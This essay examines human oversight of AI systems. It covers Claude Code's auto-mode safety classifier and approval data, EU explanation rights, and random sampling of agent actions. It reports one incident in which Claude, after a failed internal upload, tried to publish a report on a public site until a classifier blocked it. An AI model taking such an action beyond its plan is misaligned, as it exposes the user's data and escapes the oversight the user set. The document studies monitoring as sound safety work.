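Anthropic published these figures to justify making "auto mode" the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code in August 2026. In this mode, a classifier labels each action safe or risky and blocks the risky ones. If it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers rejected only six that the classifier allowed, so using both would have caught 943. The testers rejected 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so commands that got past the classifier were more likely to get past the testers too.

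The published results do not include how many safe commands the classifier blocked. This matters because a classifier could catch every dangerous command by blocking everything, which would make it useless. At Gusto, one of the companies using auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a blocked action, which suggests that the classifier does not interrupt most work.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because a language model graded the harm and users chose their own mode. Some may have chosen manual approval because their work was risky.

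Users won't hear about an unsafe action if a classifier wrongly labels it safe, just as they won't learn what an on-demand explanation says if they never open it. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems a company's customers rely on).

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Many people had stopped approving each action before the default changed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

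Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which new users check every step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If that is right, users who give fewer approvals are aiming their oversight better rather than reducing it.

The reasons for interruptions only partly support this. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds. If beginners and experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, beginners correct the agent or add context in about 1.6% of turns and experienced users in about 2.9%. That increase is much smaller than the increase in all interruptions, and users who add context are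 not always responding to an error.

The rise may have other causes. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. The original settings required newcomers to approve each action, so they had less need to interrupt. And people who reach 750 sessions are heavy users who may have worked differently from the start. Following the same people over time would show whether experience changes how they supervise an agent.

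Users also have to interrupt the agent in time. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% last more than 45 minutes, long enough for the user to be doing something else. If the agent deletes a database while the user is away, stopping it afterwards won't recover the data.

Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Fewer checks therefore don't necessarily lead to worse results. But these changes could come from better models, better supervision or both, and Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded.

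#### Checking the plan

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. This is the best sign that people can focus their attention where it is most useful, since a plan covers many actions and reading it can save much more work than reading one command. But some users probably rejected plans because they preferred another approach, not because they found an error.

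Approving a plan also doesn't cover what an agent does when the plan fails. In one incident inside Anthropic, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Someone approving the plan would have had no reason to object to the internal upload. The classifier blocked the attempt to publish the report and prompted the user to decide what to do.

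Beretta and Rinzivillo describe the same difficulty with timing explanations for agents. Explanations before the work starts help people plan but can overload them. Explanations during the work let people intervene but break their concentration, and explanations afterwards come too late to prevent harm.

Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands tested people who approved each action, but not people who let the agent run and watched it. Researchers could settle whether oversight by interruption works by simulating the same commands in both kinds of session and counting how many people stop the agent in time. The interruption data alone show that experienced users are still involved, but not how many errors they catch.

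### Who asks in European law

Either the person who uses a system to make decisions (the overseer) or the person a decision is about (the affected person) can request an explanation. European law treats the two separately.

| Provision | Whom it concerns | What it requires | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Overseer | A design that lets people oversee the system effectively | Not yet applicable |
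| AI Act, Article 86 | Affected person | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Applicable since August 2026, but its reach is uncertain |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15(1)(h) | Affected person | Meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision | Applicable since May 2018 |

#### The overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, which include many programs that assess people's credit or screen job applicants. Companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, and overrule it. The article does not require anyone to open an explanation. A company could add a "why?" link and argue that users can therefore interpret the output, but the link would be weak evidence of effective oversight if the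 company's logs showed that users almost never clicked it.

Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems put on the market before those dates will be exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

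#### The affected person

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to an explanation from an organisation that used an AI system to make a decision about them. The right covers most types of system listed in Annex III. It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The guide *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that the right covers decisions in which a human took part, so it can apply to decision support systems.

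The Omnibus did not change Article 86 or add it to the postponed provisions. The right to an explanation has therefore applied since 2 August 2026 under the amended Article 113, which sets the Act's dates. However, the rules that classify a system as high-risk were postponed, and the exemption for systems already on the market refers to the whole Act. A bank could therefore argue that its existing credit program is not yet subject to Article 86. An applicant could reply that lawmakers would have postponed the right if they had wanted it delayed, and that explaining a decision does not require the missing technical standards. Relying on the right is risky until a court decides.

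People also need to know that AI was involved before they can ask about it. Article 26 of the AI Act will require organisations to tell people when a system listed in Annex III helps to make a decision about them, but that part of the Act has been postponed.

The GDPR gives people an older right to ask. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when an organisation makes decisions about them solely by automated means. The EU Court of Justice read this category broadly in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains. A credit score counts as an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The rule may not apply when a bank clerk judges independently and treats the score as one consideration among many.

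#### A phone contract for €10 a month

In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025, case C-203/22), the CJEU explained what this information must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025).

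The explanation must enable the person "to understand and challenge the automated decision", according to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that the company must describe the procedure and principles so the person can understand which of their personal data it used. The company does not have to disclose the algorithm. If it believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must inform an authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

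The customer got a ruling three years after the Viennese court decided to refer the case. Few people would go that far over a phone contract. Most requests take much less effort, but even sending an email takes more than clicking a "why?" link, and the reply may take weeks.

An affected person also has advantages over the overseer. They have more to lose from a wrong decision, and they know facts about their own life that the system may have missed, such as the reason for a gap in employment.

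But people rarely question a decision in their favour. The furniture maker in the earlier example would not want to challenge a bank's decision to offer a loan it should have refused. Nor would Article 86 provide a right to an explanation, because it covers only adverse decisions. Requests from applicants can therefore help to expose wrongful refusals, but finding wrongful approvals depends on the overseer.

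Neither the GDPR nor Article 86 of the EU AI Act requires organisations to publish how many requests they receive, so outsiders can't calculate what share of decisions lead to a request. Court cases are a poor substitute because few disputes reach court.

### The case for explanations that few people open

An explanation can be worth providing even if hardly anyone reads it. *Normative vs Pragmatic* (Eiband, Schneider and Buschek, 2018) contrasts two views of what explanations are for. On the normative view, people have a right to an explanation, and having the option is "critical and sufficient". The explanation can be long and sit on a separate help page. On the pragmatic view, explanations exist to help people use a system well, so they should appear in small pieces during the task. Eiband and colleagues expect very few people to use a separate page, but they think a system can combine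 both, with the right to an explanation as a minimum.

Intelligent systems have been compared to cars. Most drivers don't know how their car works, but they could find out if it did something unexpected. The comparison is good but leaves out that drivers can also trust cars because mechanics and safety inspectors examine them. AI explanations need people in similar roles to read them.

Eiband and colleagues suggest that offering explanations may create "background trust" even in people who never open them. This could be harmful if nobody inspects the explanations. Users might trust a system because it offers explanations, ask for fewer as a result, and never learn that they are poor.

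#### One request on behalf of many

A low request rate is less of a problem when the same error affects many people. Suppose a lender's program wrongly marks down 300 applicants for the same reason, and each has an independent 1% chance of asking for an explanation. The probability that at least one asks is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If that person recognises the fault and the lender corrects the program, future applicants avoid the error, and the lender can reconsider the other 299.

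This requires the explanation to mention the faulty reason and the person to recognize that it is wrong. Even then, the lender could approve that one application without fixing the program. A regulator that learned of the complaint could require the lender to fix it.

Auditors can find faults that no single applicant could. An applicant who learns that their postcode lowered their score can't tell whether the lender's program treated similar applicants the same way, but an auditor with 1,000 explanations can compare them. The possibility of an audit or a lawsuit also gives the lender a reason to examine its program before anyone asks.

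For these purposes, the organisation should have the system record its reasons when it makes a decision, as MYCIN did. If the organisation instead asks a language model to explain the decision months later, the answer may be convincing but fail to describe what produced the decision.

Auditors and courts have the time and training to read long, technical explanations, which is a good reason to keep explanations that few people open. But an audit next year will come too late to stop a clerk who is about to approve a bad loan.

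### Reviewing a random sample

An organisation can also choose outputs at random and have someone check them thoroughly. An error that looks ordinary then has the same chance of review as one that looks odd.

Suppose a reviewer checks 100 of the 1,000 outputs in the example. The sample will contain about five errors, one odd-looking and four ordinary-looking. If the reviewer finds 80% of them, they will catch four on average, including 3.2 ordinary-looking ones. Users who ask for explanations catch only 0.7 ordinary-looking errors across all 1,000 outputs.

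Random review takes much longer, though. At five minutes per output, the reviewer needs more than eight hours. If users also ask about 7% of the 950 correct outputs, they open about 75 explanations in total and read 38, which takes 25 minutes at 40 seconds each. Per hour of work, requests catch about eleven times as many errors as random review does. Since requests take little time and catch a few errors, an organisation has no reason to remove the button.

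Random review is more useful for faults that repeat. Suppose the rule that counted the furniture maker's unsold stock as cash causes 20 of the 50 errors, and all 20 look ordinary. The reviewer has about an 80% chance of finding at least one. Users have a 30% chance, because the probability that someone asks about any given error, reads the explanation and sees the problem is less than 2%. Once the organisation knows about the rule, it can correct all 20 cases and prevent new ones.

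A random sample also shows how often the system is wrong. If a perfect reviewer finds five errors in 100 outputs, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 11%. Telling users this figure could help them judge when an explanation is worth reading. The organisation could also use it to test whether people ask for explanations when there is an error. If the estimate is 50 errors per 1,000 outputs and users report two, about 96% of the errors go unreported.

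For this to work, reviewers should assess each case before they see the system's recommendation. Otherwise they may accept ordinary-looking errors for the same reasons users do. They also need enough time and few enough cases that they don't start clicking through them.

#### Sampling the work of agents

For its February study, Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as editing a file or sending a message) from the traffic of developers who build agents on its models. Claude then rated how risky each action was and how independently the agent was working. About 80% of the actions appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to involve a human in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions.

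Anthropic included these actions whether or not a user had found them suspicious. Its comparison of flagged sessions, however, covered only sessions that the safety systems had picked out, so it can't show how common serious harm is overall.

However, a reviewer can still misjudge randomly selected actions. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the true shares of actions with safeguards and with a human involved are probably lower. Privacy rules also prevented staff from inspecting the underlying data. The study sampled single actions, so it could miss harm that arises from a sequence of harmless-looking steps. Someone checking an agent for errors would do better to sample whole tasks.

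Random review is also poor at finding rare disasters. If one output in 1,000 would cause serious harm, a sample of 100 has about a 10% chance of including such an output. An organisation can improve the odds by checking a larger share of the outputs with the most at stake, such as the biggest loans or actions that an agent can't undo. It should select these by the size of the possible loss rather than by how odd they look, because otherwise the review would again depend on suspicion.
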